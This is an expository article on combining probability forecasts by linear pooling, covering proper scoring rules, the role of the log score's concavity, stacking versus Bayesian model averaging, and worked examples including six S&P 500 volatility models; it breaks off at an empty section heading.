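# Optimal linear pooling of probability forecasts: the role of the log score's concavity, and which other scoring rules give the same results

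## Probability forecasts, scoring rules and weighted averages of forecasts

A probability forecast is a probability distribution over possible outcomes, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a full curve of probabilities for next year's inflation. People who need such a forecast often have several, from rival models or different experts. The standard way to combine them is the linear pool, a weighted average of the distributions. The forecasters or models in the pool are called its members.

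The usual way to choose a pool's weights is to find those that would have earned the best average score on past forecasts whose outcomes are known. The score is most often the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. The log score is concave in the forecast, so an average of forecasts scores at least as high as the average of their scores. Logarithms also turn products into sums, which ties what a pool can achieve to an entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Several other scores are concave, but only the logarithm turns products into sums. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (2021), a paper on pool weights that vary with the input, remarks that most of its proofs use only concavity, so some of the results could extend to other concave scores. The main problem in moving from the log score to another score is working out which results extend.

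### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule S turns a forecast P and an outcome y into a number, S(P, y). Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat the score as a reward, so higher is better. Most later papers treat it as a loss, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Switching conventions only reverses the signs, so a rule that is concave as a reward is convex as a loss.

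Not every rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose the reward is simply the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Someone who believes that rain has a 70% chance expects 0.58 from reporting 70%, and 0.70 from reporting certainty, so exaggeration pays. A proper scoring rule removes this temptation. Write S(P, Q) for the expected score of the report P when the outcome comes from the distribution Q. The rule is proper if

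S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for all P and Q,

and strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q. Squared error on the forecast's mean, with a minus sign, is proper without being strictly proper, because two distributions with the same mean always get the same score.

Every proper rule also has a divergence and an entropy. The divergence, d(P, Q) = S(Q, Q) − S(P, Q), is the expected score that a forecaster loses by reporting P when Q is true. It is never negative, because the rule is proper. The entropy, H(Q) = −S(Q, Q), measures how uncertain an outcome from Q is to someone who knows Q. (Gneiting and Raftery call S(Q, Q) the entropy, without the minus sign.) In the table, p and q are the probabilities or densities of P and Q, and F and G are their cumulative distributions, so F(x) is the probability under P of an outcome no greater than x.

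| Rule | Score for outcome y | Divergence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | log p(y) | ∑ q log(q/p) | −∑ q log q |
| Brier, for a yes/no event | −(p − y)², where y is 1 or 0 | (p − q)² | q(1 − q) |
| CRPS, for a number | −∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx | ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx | ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx |

The log score's divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and its entropy is Shannon entropy; for continuous outcomes, an integral replaces the sum. In the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the term 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome y is at most the threshold x and 0 otherwise. The integrand at each threshold is the Brier loss for the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, and the CRPS integrates this loss over all thresholds. With more than two categories, the Brier score is minus the sum of the squared differences between each category's forecast probability and its outcome,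 coded as 1 if the category occurred and 0 if it did not.

The log score depends on the forecast only through the probability or density at the outcome that occurred. With three or more possible outcomes, it is the only smooth proper rule of that kind, up to rescaling and terms that do not involve the forecast. A forecast that gave zero probability to the actual outcome scores minus infinity, whereas the Brier score of a yes/no forecast never falls below −1. The CRPS takes account of how far from the outcome the forecast placed its probability. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the guide to the scoringrules software library, gives an example with three ordered categories, of which the third occurs. One forecast put all its probability on the first category and another put all of it on the second. The log and Brier scores rate the two equally, although the second came closer. Applying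 the Brier score to cumulative probabilities, as the CRPS does for numerical outcomes, gives −2 to the first forecast and −1 to the second.

The divergences also differ in symmetry. Under the log score, reporting 0.1 when the true probability is 0.5 worsens the expected score by 0.511, and reporting 0.5 when the true probability is 0.1 worsens it by 0.368. Under the Brier score, both errors worsen it by 0.16.

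### Pooling, selection and stacking

With members P₁, …, Pₙ and weights w₁, …, wₙ that are non-negative and sum to one, the linear pool is

P_w = w₁P₁ + … + wₙPₙ.

If two forecasters put the chance of rain at 0.1 and 0.5, pooling their forecasts with equal weights gives 0.3. For continuous quantities, the pool averages the probability curves rather than the predicted values. For example, an equally weighted pool of two bell curves centred on 0 and 6, each with a standard deviation of 1, has two peaks and almost no probability near 3.

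Linear pooling has the advantage that if every member gives an event the same probability, so does the pool. It is also the only scheme in which combining joint forecasts of several quantities and then extracting the forecast for one of them gives the same result as combining the forecasts for that quantity directly. This is a 1984 result by Genest, cited by Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2024) in *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings*.

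Selection means using one member alone, which amounts to a pool with all its weight on that member. Stacking means choosing the weights to maximise the average score on outcomes that the members were not fitted to:

maximise (1/n) ∑ᵢ S(∑ₖ wₖ Pₖ,₋ᵢ , yᵢ) over the weights,

where Pₖ,₋ᵢ is member k's forecast of observation i after fitting to all the other observations. Without that precaution, a very flexible model would collect weight for having memorised the data. This is the definition that Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give, and it works with any proper rule S.

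According to Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, Stone introduced the term "opinion pool" in 1961 for a group whose members agree on what they want but disagree about the probabilities. Stacking began separately, in machine learning. Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, trained a second-level algorithm on the held-out predictions of several others, and treated the older practice of choosing the best performer in cross-validation as a special case. Breiman (1996), in *Stacked Regressions*, found the combination by least squares with non-negative coefficients. Both combined point predictions. For whole distributions, Hall and Mitchell (2007), in *Combining density forecasts*, proposed the non-negative weights that maximise the pool's log score. Geweke and Amisano then worked out the properties of such pools and tested them on daily returns of the S&P 500 stock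 index, where models that looked clearly inferior on their own still received positive weight. Yao and colleagues (2018) extended stacking from point predictions to full Bayesian predictive distributions.

### Two kinds of curvature

In this subject, "convex" and "concave" can describe either of two different functions, so it is easy to mistake a theorem about one for a theorem about the other.

One is the expected score of an honest report, S(Q, Q), as a function of the belief Q. For every proper rule it is convex. The proof, which Gneiting and Raftery give in a line, starts from a fixed report P. The expected score S(P, Q) is an average over outcomes with Q supplying the weights, so it is linear in Q. Propriety makes S(Q, Q) the largest of these linear functions at each Q, and the upper envelope of a family of straight lines is convex. It follows that

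S(P_w, P_w) ≤ ∑ wᵢ S(Pᵢ, Pᵢ).

Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, states the same inequality for losses, where it says that the pool's entropy is at least the weighted average entropy of its members. With the log score and equally weighted forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5, the pool's entropy is 0.611 and the members' average entropy is 0.509. The gap, 0.102, is the weighted average divergence between the members and the pool, which Krüger uses to measure the members' disagreement.

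The pool's expected score, on the left, is calculated as if the pool were true, while each member's expected score, on the right, is calculated as if that member's own forecast were true. The pool's is lower because someone torn between two views is more uncertain than the holders of those views are on average, and so expects a lower score. This doesn't mean that pooling makes forecasts worse, since the inequality doesn't compare how the forecasts score on the same outcome.

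A scoring rule is concave if, for every fixed outcome y, S(P, y) is a concave function of the report P. Proper scoring rules need not be concave, and Gneiting and Raftery's characterisation helps to show why. If S(Q, Q) is drawn as a convex surface over the possible beliefs, S(P, y) is the height, above the corner where y is certain, of the plane that touches the surface at P. Convexity keeps the plane under the surface, but it does not guarantee that the height at the corner rises ever more slowly as P moves towards that corner, as concavity requires. The log score, the Brier score and the CRPS are all concave. The spherical score, which divides the probability given to the outcome by the length of the forecast's probability vector, is proper but not concave.

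### The averaging inequality

Applied to a pool, the definition of a concave rule reads

S(P_w, y) ≥ ∑ wᵢ S(Pᵢ, y) for every outcome y and all weights.

Pooling relies on this fact, not on the logarithm's second property. Allen and colleagues prove the fact for kernel scores, the family of minus squared distances that includes the Brier score and the CRPS, and remark that it clearly holds for any rule that is concave in the forecast.

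With equal weights, the earlier forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 pool to 0.3. If the event occurs, the pool's log score is log 0.3 = −1.204, while the members score −2.303 and −0.693, an average of −1.498. If it does not occur, the pool scores log 0.7 = −0.357, while the members score −0.105 and −0.693, an average of −0.399. The pool therefore beats the average by 0.294 if the event occurs and by 0.043 if it does not. Allen and colleagues say it is an open question how the choice of scoring rule affects the size of this gap.

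The right-hand side is the expected score from picking one member at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. Pooling the forecasts with the same weights gives at least that score, whatever the outcome. Neither method requires knowing which members are good. If the weights stay fixed, the inequality also holds for averages over many outcomes, so the pool's average score is never below that of its worst member.

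Despite the inequality, the pool can score worse than its best member. On any single outcome, its log score cannot exceed the best member's, because the pooled probability lies between the lowest and highest that the members gave. In the example, the second forecaster beats the pool if the event occurs, and the first beats it if the event does not. The pool can beat every member only over a run of outcomes in which different members do well at different times. If the event's true probability is 0.3, the pool's expected log score is −0.611, against −0.765 for the forecaster at 0.1 and −0.693 for the one at 0.5. If the true probability is 0.5, the second forecaster's expected score is still −0.693, but the equal pool's drops to −0.780.

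### What "optimal" means

An optimal linear pool uses the weights that give the best average score on a given set of outcomes. Putting all the weight on one member is one of the options, so the optimal pool scores at least as high on those outcomes as the best single member, whether or not the scoring rule is concave. On new outcomes, the pool can do worse than the single member that scored best on the original outcomes, because its weights may reflect noise.

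The optimal pool is the best weighted average of its members' forecasts, but not necessarily the best possible forecast. If the true probability of rain is 0.7, no weighted average of 0.1 and 0.5 can reach it. The optimal pool puts all its weight on the second forecaster and has an expected log score of −0.693, while a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of −0.611. Geweke and Amisano prove a general version of this result, that some model outside the pool must have a log score at least as good as the optimal pool's, and in general better. They interpret positive weights on several members as evidence that none of them is the true model, because a true model would end up with all the weight as the data accumulate. Bayesian model averaging instead weights each model by its posterior probability of being true. With enough data, it puts almost all its weight on the member closest to the truth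 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, even when all the members are wrong and a mixture would predict better.

A pool is optimal only under a particular score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. For example, suppose an event has probability 0.1, and one forecaster always reports 0.01 while another always reports 0.2. Under the Brier score, their expected losses relative to reporting 0.1 are 0.0081 and 0.0100, so the first forecaster is better. Under the log score, they are 0.144 and 0.037, so the second is better. Changing the score can therefore change which member deserves the weight, even when both scores are proper and concave.

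## Fitting pool weights with the log score

Fitting a pool with the log score takes one number from each member for each past outcome: the density that the member gave to the outcome before anyone knew it. Write pₜᵢ for the density that member i gave to outcome t, with n members and T outcomes. The weights maximise

f(w) = (1/T) ∑ₜ log(w₁pₜ₁ + … + wₙpₜₙ)

over non-negative weights that sum to one.

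Hall and Mitchell justified this objective on the grounds that, as T grows, the average approaches the pool's expected log score, which is lower than the true distribution's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. In the limit, the pool with the highest score is therefore also the closest to the true distribution, and finding it doesn't require knowing that distribution. The method also doesn't require any of the pooled forecasts to be the true distribution, an advantage that *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) mentions.

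The units of the outcome don't affect the best weights. Measuring returns in percentages instead of fractions, for example, multiplies every member's density by the same factor, which only adds a constant to f. If all members but one gave zero density to an observed outcome, the remaining member must get positive weight, however badly it did on the other outcomes, because any pool without it scores minus infinity.

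### Collecting the densities

For a time series, the table of densities is the members' forecasting record. Geweke and Amisano require only that each density for time t use information available at time t − 1, so the density can come from a formal model or from judgement alone.

When the observations have no time order, leave-one-out densities take the place of past forecasts. The direct method refits every member once per observation, which can be very slow for Bayesian models. Yao and colleagues avoid the refits with Pareto-smoothed importance sampling, which works from a single fit of each member:

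1. Fit the member to all the data and draw parameter values θ₁, …, θ_S from its posterior, the distribution of the parameters given the data.
2. For observation t, weight each draw by 1/p(yₜ | θₛ). Dividing by the likelihood of yₜ cancels the influence that yₜ had on the fit.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest weights, and replace those weights with the values expected under the fitted curve.
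4. Average p(yₜ | θₛ) over the draws, using the smoothed weights.

Without the smoothing, the estimate is the harmonic mean of the likelihoods, which a few small values dominate. Four draws with likelihoods 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01 have a harmonic mean of 0.038. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) smooths the S/5 or 3√S largest importance weights, whichever is fewer, which is about 190 for 4,000 draws. The fitted curve's shape parameter, k̂, measures how heavy the tail of these weights is. When k̂ exceeds 0.7, the estimate is unreliable, and Yao and colleagues refit the member without the held-out observation.

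Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, found support for this threshold when they ran the method 100 times on each of 37 combinations of models and data sets, many chosen for their difficulty. The method was accurate when k̂ was at most 0.7 for every observation. When any observation had a higher k̂, the method usually overestimated the member's total log score, in one case by 249, and its estimate of its own error was mostly 4 to 17 times too small. Such overestimates could give too much weight to members that fit badly.

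Even after refitting, the estimate comes out too low if the omitted observation lies far out in the tail of the member's forecast, because few of the new draws land where the observation is likely. In Vehtari and Bockting's worst case, the total was 78 too low. They recommend combining the draws from the refits with those from the original fit, which requires no further simulation. They also point out that this problem is often a symptom of a model that doesn't fit, in which case improving the model helps more than improving the calculation.

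Leave-one-out densities are unsuitable for time-dependent data because each pool member is still fitted to observations made after the one left out. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026) therefore uses one-step-ahead densities instead, and otherwise keeps the same objective.

### Why the objective has a single peak

Write mₜ = ∑ᵢ wᵢpₜᵢ for the pool's density at outcome t. The first and second derivatives of f are

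∂f/∂wᵢ = (1/T) ∑ₜ pₜᵢ/mₜ

∂²f/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = −(1/T) ∑ₜ pₜᵢpₜⱼ/mₜ².

To see the curvature in any direction v = (v₁, …, vₙ), multiply the second derivatives by vᵢvⱼ and add them up:

−(1/T) ∑ₜ (∑ᵢ vᵢpₜᵢ / mₜ)².

This second derivative is minus an average of squares, so it is never positive and f is concave. A concave function has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck, so a search that climbs until it can climb no further has found the best weights. The same conclusion follows without calculus for any concave scoring rule, because the pooled forecast is linear in the weights and a concave function of a linear function is concave.

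The curvature is zero only in directions that leave the pool's density at every outcome unchanged, so the optimal densities m₁, …, m_T are always unique. The weights are also unique unless weight can be moved between members without changing any of those densities. Yao and colleagues give the example of a list that contains the same model twice, where any split of the weight between the copies gives the same pooled forecast and therefore the same score. Near-copies create a long ridge on which very different weights score almost equally.

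### The optimality condition

At the best weights, moving a little weight from one member to another cannot raise f. So the derivative ∂f/∂wᵢ must take a common value λ for every member with positive weight, and must be no larger than λ for every member without. Multiplying each derivative by its weight and summing gives

λ = ∑ᵢ wᵢ ∂f/∂wᵢ = (1/T) ∑ₜ mₜ/mₜ = 1.

Hence, writing rᵢ for the average ratio of member i's density to the pool's,

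rᵢ = (1/T) ∑ₜ pₜᵢ/mₜ = 1 if wᵢ > 0, and rᵢ ≤ 1 if wᵢ = 0.

Because f is concave, any weights that satisfy this condition are optimal. A member gets positive weight if the ratio of its density to that of the best pool fitted without it averages more than 1. This can happen even if the member's density is far below the pool's on most days, because a few outcomes to which the pool gave very little density can raise the average above 1.

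The equality of the derivatives follows from concavity alone, so a similar condition holds for other smooth concave scores. Their common value is 1 under the log score because the derivative of the logarithm is a reciprocal. Under another score, the common value is generally not known in advance.

The condition also explains why a pool fitted to a short record often gives all the weight to one member. With two members, A and B, both get weight only if the average ratio of A's density to B's and the average ratio of B's to A's both exceed 1. If there are two outcomes and A's density is 10% above B's at one, both members get weight only if A's density is between 8.3% and 10% below B's at the other. In *Practical considerations for optimal weights in density forecast combination*, Vasnev and Pauwels (2013) considered the case where A's density is always within 10% of B's and every combination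 of gaps in that range is equally likely. They found that the best pool for two outcomes gives weight to both members only 2.9% of the time.

The same problem can occur with longer records. Vasnev and Pauwels pooled four models that forecast whether the Federal Reserve would cut, hold or raise its interest rate. For the first 41 of 67 meetings, the optimal weights put all the weight on the model that used unemployment claims. Over the whole period, the optimally weighted pool had an average log score of −0.88, compared with −0.86 for equal weights and −1.10 for the unemployment model alone. They advise setting aside data just for training the weights.

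### A multiplicative update

The optimality condition suggests an algorithm. Start with positive weights, compute each member's average ratio rᵢ, and multiply:

new wᵢ = wᵢ × rᵢ.

Members with ratios above 1 gain weight and those with ratios below 1 lose it. The new weights sum to one because ∑ᵢ wᵢrᵢ = 1. Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012), in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, derived the update for pools with many members and proved that no step lowers the score. The update is the expectation–maximisation algorithm for mixture proportions.

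The proof is short. Let bₜᵢ = wᵢpₜᵢ/mₜ, the share of the pool's density at outcome t that comes from member i. Under any new weights w′, the pool's density changes by the factor ∑ᵢ bₜᵢ(w′ᵢ/wᵢ). The logarithm is concave, so the log of this weighted average is at least ∑ᵢ bₜᵢ log(w′ᵢ/wᵢ). Averaging over outcomes, the gain in f is at least

∑ᵢ wᵢrᵢ log(w′ᵢ/wᵢ).

This lower bound is largest at w′ᵢ = wᵢrᵢ, where it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the old weights from the new ones, which cannot be negative. The inequality follows from the logarithm's concavity. Because the logarithm also turns products into sums, each new weight separates from everything else, and the best weights have an explicit formula.

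Geweke and Amisano's smallest example has three models and two periods. The entries are the densities that the models gave to the outcomes.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Period 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, the pool's density is 0.5 in both periods. The ratio of model A's density to the pool's averages 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and for B and C the average is (0.1/0.5 + 1.0/0.5)/2 = 1.1. One update therefore multiplies A's weight by 0.8 and the other two weights by 1.1. The score in the table is the sum over the two periods.

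| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Pool's density | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 | −1.386 |
| After one step | 0.267 | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.510 | −1.347 |
| After two steps | 0.209 | 0.395 | 0.395 | 0.519 | −1.313 |
| Optimum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.550 | −1.196 |

At the optimum, the average ratio is exactly 1 for B and C and 0.4/0.55 = 0.73 for A, as the condition requires. The update converges slowly. A's weight is still 0.02 after ten steps, and it never reaches exactly zero.

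The user can also decide when to stop by checking the ratios. From any starting weights, the average score can rise by at most the logarithm of the largest ratio. In this example, the limit at equal weights is log 1.1 = 0.095 per period, which happens to equal the gain available.

Conflitti and colleagues tried the method on the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters. They kept 63 forecasters and refitted the weights each quarter on the previous five years. For inflation one year ahead, the average log score was −1.93, compared with −2.17 for the equally weighted average that the bank publishes, a gap of 2.4 standard errors. For output growth the scores were almost the same, at −2.08 and −2.09. They called the gains modest and suggested that the forecasters may have been too similar.

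### Which members get weight

In the three-model example, A has the best log score of any single model, −1.833 against −2.303 for B and C, but its weight in the optimal pool is zero. B and C each do very badly in one period, but in different ones, so an equal mix of the two has a density of 0.55 in both periods. Moving weight to A, whose density is 0.4 in both, would lower the score. With only two models, the better one always gets some weight, because dropping it would leave only the worse one.

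Six propositions in Geweke and Amisano's paper describe which models receive weight in a pool. Propositions 1 and 2 formally state that a true model receives all the weight in the long run, first in a pool of two and then in larger pools. The expected ratio of any other model's density p to the true density q is ∫ q(p/q) = ∫ p = 1, which is exactly the threshold a model must exceed to receive weight. In a finite sample the average ratio will fall above or below 1 by chance, so a true model may well share weight with false ones. The propositions also imply that if two models that are not special cases of each other have the same long-run score, neither is true.

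Propositions 3 to 5 allow us to work with a small group instead of the whole list. If the best pool of many members uses only a few of them, those few remain the best pool when any of the unused members drop out (Proposition 3). If each outsider would get no weight when added to a group on its own, none would get weight when all are added together (Proposition 4). Similarly, a set of members gets no weight exactly when each of them, added alone to the remaining members, gets none (Proposition 5). This holds because the optimality condition compares each outsider with the pool separately.

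Proposition 6 allows an even simpler check. If a member gets no weight in a two-member pool with each of the others, it gets none in the full pool. Suppose A is such a member. Then the average of pₜ_A/pₜᵢ is at most 1 for every other member i. The reciprocal of a weighted average is never more than the weighted average of the reciprocals, so the average ratio of A's probability to that of any pool of the others is at most a weighted average of these pairwise averages, and therefore at most 1.

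The converse is false, as the three-model example shows. Model A gets two-thirds of the weight when pooled with B alone or with C alone, for a score of −1.715. A second small table shows that a model with zero weight in some two-model pool cannot always be excluded from the full pool.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Period 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Period 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
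| Period 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The optimal pool weights the three models equally. The pooled density is then 1 in every period, and the average ratio of each model's density to the pooled density is also 1. But when A is pooled only with B, it gets zero weight, because the average of A/B is 0.995, which is below 1. A improves the pool only when C is also included to offset it.

Propositions 1 and 2 hold for any strictly proper score, not only the log score. Proposition 3 doesn't require concavity, because removing unchosen options doesn't change the best choice. Propositions 4 and 5 require a concave score that is smooth in the weights. The proof of Proposition 6 uses the density ratios directly, so another score would need a different proof.

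### Why Bayesian model averaging ends up with one model

Bayesian model averaging uses the same table of past forecast densities in a different way. It multiplies each member's densities together and weights the member by the result:

wᵢ ∝ (prior probability of i) × ∏ₜ pₜᵢ.

Bayesian model averaging multiplies each member's prior weight by the product of the densities it gave the outcomes, which is the exponential of its total log score. With equal prior weights, a member that leads another by an average of 0.05 per outcome is favoured by odds of about 150 to 1 after 100 outcomes and about 5 × 10²¹ to 1 after 1,000. The weight ends up on one member because the total lead grows with the sample. Stacking averages the members' densities at each outcome before taking the logarithm, so a member can earn weight by giving high density to outcomes the others predicted poorly.

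Geweke and Amisano's *Prediction with Misspecified Models* (2012) constructs a case with two fixed densities, both wrong. The first is good most of the time but gives a probability below 0.001 to a range of outcomes that occurs about 5% of the time. The second covers that range but puts a quarter of its probability where almost nothing happens. In samples of 100, their expected log scores are −269.1 and −307.5, and Bayesian averaging gives the second a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. The optimal pool gives it a weight of 0.092 and has an expected score of −230.3, which closes most of the gap between the first density and the true distribution, whose expected score is −225.3.

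They found the same pattern with three macroeconomic models that forecast seven US series each quarter from 1966 to 2010. A dynamic factor model, which explains many series by a few common influences, had the best average log score, −6.107. A vector autoregression, which predicts each series from recent values of all of them, had the worst, −6.295. From the early 1970s, Bayesian averaging put essentially all the weight on the factor model. But the vector autoregression was the best of the three between 1985 and 2007, and the optimal pool gave it increasing weight in those years. The best fixed weights for the full period, chosen in hindsight, scored −5.801, while equal weights scored −5.803.

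*Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) shows that stacking and Bayesian model averaging give the same weights if the true model is among the candidates and one computes the expected log score by treating the posterior model probabilities as the true probabilities. The optimal stacking weights are then those same probabilities, because the log score is strictly proper. The two methods otherwise differ because stacking does not normally assume that the true model is among the candidates.

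Even when the true model is among the candidates, Bayesian averaging depends heavily on the prior for each model's parameters. Widening a vague prior tenfold hardly changes a model's predictions, but it can cut the model's posterior probability by a factor of about ten. Yao and colleagues simulated data from a regression on 15 variables and compared 15 candidate models, the k-th using the first k variables. With large samples, every method except Bayesian averaging and its close relative, selection by marginal likelihood, put its weight on the full, correct model.

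Bayesian averaging is also sensitive to duplicate candidates. In another of their simulations, the data come from a normal distribution centred on 3.4, and the candidates are eight normals centred on 1, 2, …, 8, all with a standard deviation of 1. As data accumulate, Bayesian averaging settles on the candidate at 3. This pool fails the optimality condition, since the candidate at 4 has an expected density ratio of e^0.4 ≈ 1.49 to the one at 3, which exceeds 1. Adding extra copies of the candidate at 4 raised its weight under Bayesian averaging and made the predictions worse at a sample size of 15, but did not affect stacking.

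Stacking has the weaker record in very small samples, where its weights are unstable. Yao and colleagues found the leave-one-out approximation poor when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (2026) concludes that stacking often does better when no single model clearly dominates. This makes sense because a pool adds little when one model is nearly right.

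Mitchell and Hall (2005), in *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC*, used a form of Bayesian averaging to weight the inflation forecasts of the Bank of England and a British research institute. They warned that combining densities in this way might not help even on the data used to set the weights. Two years later they proposed choosing the weights to maximise the pool's log score directly, which guarantees that the pool scores at least as well on those data as the best single forecast.

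Estimating the members' parameters together with the weights turns the pool into a mixture model. With unlimited data, this can only improve the log score. In an example of Geweke and Amisano's, two models each score −1.974 per period, their best pool scores −1.866, a jointly fitted mixture −1.756, and the true process −1.419. With little data, the ranking can reverse. In Yao and colleagues' tests on samples of 4 to 50 observations, the mixture did worse than stacking and took about 30 times as long to compute.

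### Six models of the S&P 500

The main test in *Optimal Prediction Pools* uses daily S&P 500 returns. Geweke and Amisano fitted six models to rolling windows of 1,250 trading days and recorded each model's density for the next day's return. This gave 7,324 forecasts from December 1976 to December 2005.

The Gaussian model treats returns as independent draws from one normal distribution. In GARCH, volatility depends on the size of recent returns. EGARCH is a variant in which rises and falls can affect volatility differently, and t-GARCH allows for more extreme shocks. The stochastic volatility model (SV) lets volatility follow a random path of its own. The hierarchical Markov normal mixture (HMNM) switches between hidden states, each with its own mixture of normal distributions. The weights below are for the optimal six-model pool over the whole period.

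| Model | Log score alone | Weight in the pool | Score lost by removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −10,570.80 | 0 | 0 |
| GARCH | −9,574.41 | 0 | 0 |
| EGARCH | −9,549.41 | 0.319 | 19.47 |
| SV | −9,460.93 | 0 | 0 |
| HMNM | −9,336.60 | 0.264 | 31.25 |
| t-GARCH | −9,317.50 | 0.417 | 15.51 |

The t-GARCH model's log score is 19 points higher than HMNM's. In a Bayesian comparison, that would mean odds of roughly 200 million to one in favor of t-GARCH, although the scores come from rolling windows and so are not exactly the quantities such a comparison requires. Even so, the best pool of two models excludes t-GARCH. It combines EGARCH and HMNM in nearly equal parts and scores −9,280.34, which is 37 points better than t-GARCH alone, even though EGARCH alone scores 232 points below t-GARCH.

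The pool of all six models has a log score of −9,264.83, which is 53 points above the best single model. It gives about 0.7% more density to a typical day's outcome. SV gets no weight although it is third best alone, while EGARCH, which is fourth, gets almost a third of the weight. GARCH is a real-data example of the converse of Proposition 6 failing. It gets positive weight when pooled with each of the other five models separately, but none in the pool of six.

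A model's weight is a poor guide to how much it contributes to the pool. Among the models with positive weight, the order by weight is the exact reverse of the order by contribution. Removing HMNM, which has the smallest positive weight, lowers the log score most, and removing t-GARCH, which has the largest, lowers it least. EGARCH and HMNM together can make up for most of the loss of t-GARCH, but HMNM has no close substitute on the list. Measuring a model's contribution therefore requires refitting the pool without it.

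The full-period weights depend on returns up to 2005, so nobody could have used them at the time. Geweke and Amisano therefore refitted the weights each day using only past forecasts. The resulting pool scored −9,267.82, 3 points below the optimum, even though the weights varied considerably and EGARCH was still gaining weight from t-GARCH late in the period. Equal weights on the three retained models scored −9,265.62, slightly better than daily refitting, but those three models were also chosen with hindsight.

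The losses are this small because the score's first derivative is zero at the optimum in every direction that shifts weight among the retained members, so a modest error in their weights lowers the score by only a second-order amount. Geweke and Amisano concluded that more elaborate ways of combining these models would improve the forecasts very little, but left open whether the same holds for other data. Finding the best weights for all six models took only 0.22 seconds.

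## Estimating what a pool gains over the best single forecaster

Selecting a single forecaster is the same as giving that forecaster all the weight in a pool, so under any score the optimal pool does at least as well as selection on the outcomes used to fit the weights. It can do worse on new outcomes, but this risk shrinks as the number of past outcomes grows. Yao cites a proof by Le and Clarke (2017) that, for any given weights, a pool's average leave-one-out score converges to its expected score on new data. The proof covers the log score and the squared error of the forecast's mean.

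Weights fitted only to past data can keep most of the gain, as Geweke and Amisano found with their S&P 500 models. In the slides *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models*, a pool of three models refitted in real time has a total log score of −1,043.41, against −1,083.86 for the best single model.

With the log score, we can also explain why some pools gain a lot and others almost nothing. The gain depends on how often each member gives the outcome the highest density, and how much higher that density is than the other members'.

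### Winning probabilities and the hindsight-best score

Call the member that gave an outcome the highest density its winner, with ties going to the member listed first. Member k's winning probability, πₖ, is the chance that k will be the winner when outcomes come from the true distribution. The hindsight-best score, B, is the expected log score from always using the winner:

B = E[maxₖ log pₖ(y)].

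Nobody can earn this score by forecasting, because it requires choosing the member after seeing the outcome. The winners' densities don't form a probability distribution, since with K members they can total as much as K rather than 1. As a result, B can exceed the expected score of the true distribution by up to log K.

Sⱼ is member j's expected log score. Member j's shortfall from hindsight, Dⱼ = B − Sⱼ, is the winner's average lead over j, counting the lead as zero whenever j wins.

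### The two-sided bound

A pool's density at any outcome cannot exceed the winner's, so no pool can have an expected score above B.

For a limit in the other direction, take an outcome that member k wins. The pool's density there is at least wₖpₖ(y), because the other members' contributions cannot be negative. The logarithm of this product is log wₖ + log pₖ(y). Averaging over all outcomes gives

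pool's expected score ≥ B + ∑ πₖ log wₖ.

Now set each weight to the member's winning probability. The sum becomes minus the entropy of the winning probabilities, h = −∑ πₖ log πₖ. No other weights would make the bound higher, because the sum is the expected log score of a forecast of who will win, and an honest forecast maximises it. The optimal pool scores at least as well as this one, so its score S* satisfies

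B − h ≤ S* ≤ B,

and its gain over member j satisfies

Dⱼ − h ≤ S* − Sⱼ ≤ Dⱼ.

The entropy h is the most that the pool can lose through not knowing in advance which member will win. It is at most log K, which is 0.69 for two members, 2.30 for ten and 4.61 for a hundred. The gain over a single member can exceed h. If member j gives zero density to outcomes that do occur, and another member gives them positive density, then Dⱼ and the gain over j are both infinite, while h stays finite.

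Both halves of the bound can be proved without concavity. The upper half uses only the fact that an average cannot exceed its largest term, and the lower half uses the fact that the logarithm turns the product wₖpₖ(y) into the sum log wₖ + log pₖ(y).

The lower bound also holds for any rule that assigns each outcome to a member, even if another member gave that outcome a higher probability. The pool scores at least the assigned members' average log score minus the entropy of the assignment. Assigning every outcome to the best single member makes the entropy zero, so the pool scores at least as well as that member. Assigning each outcome to the member that gave it the highest probability maximizes the average score, but the entropy is usually positive, which lowers the bound. Intermediate assignments sometimes give a better bound than either.

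### A worked example with two uniform forecasts

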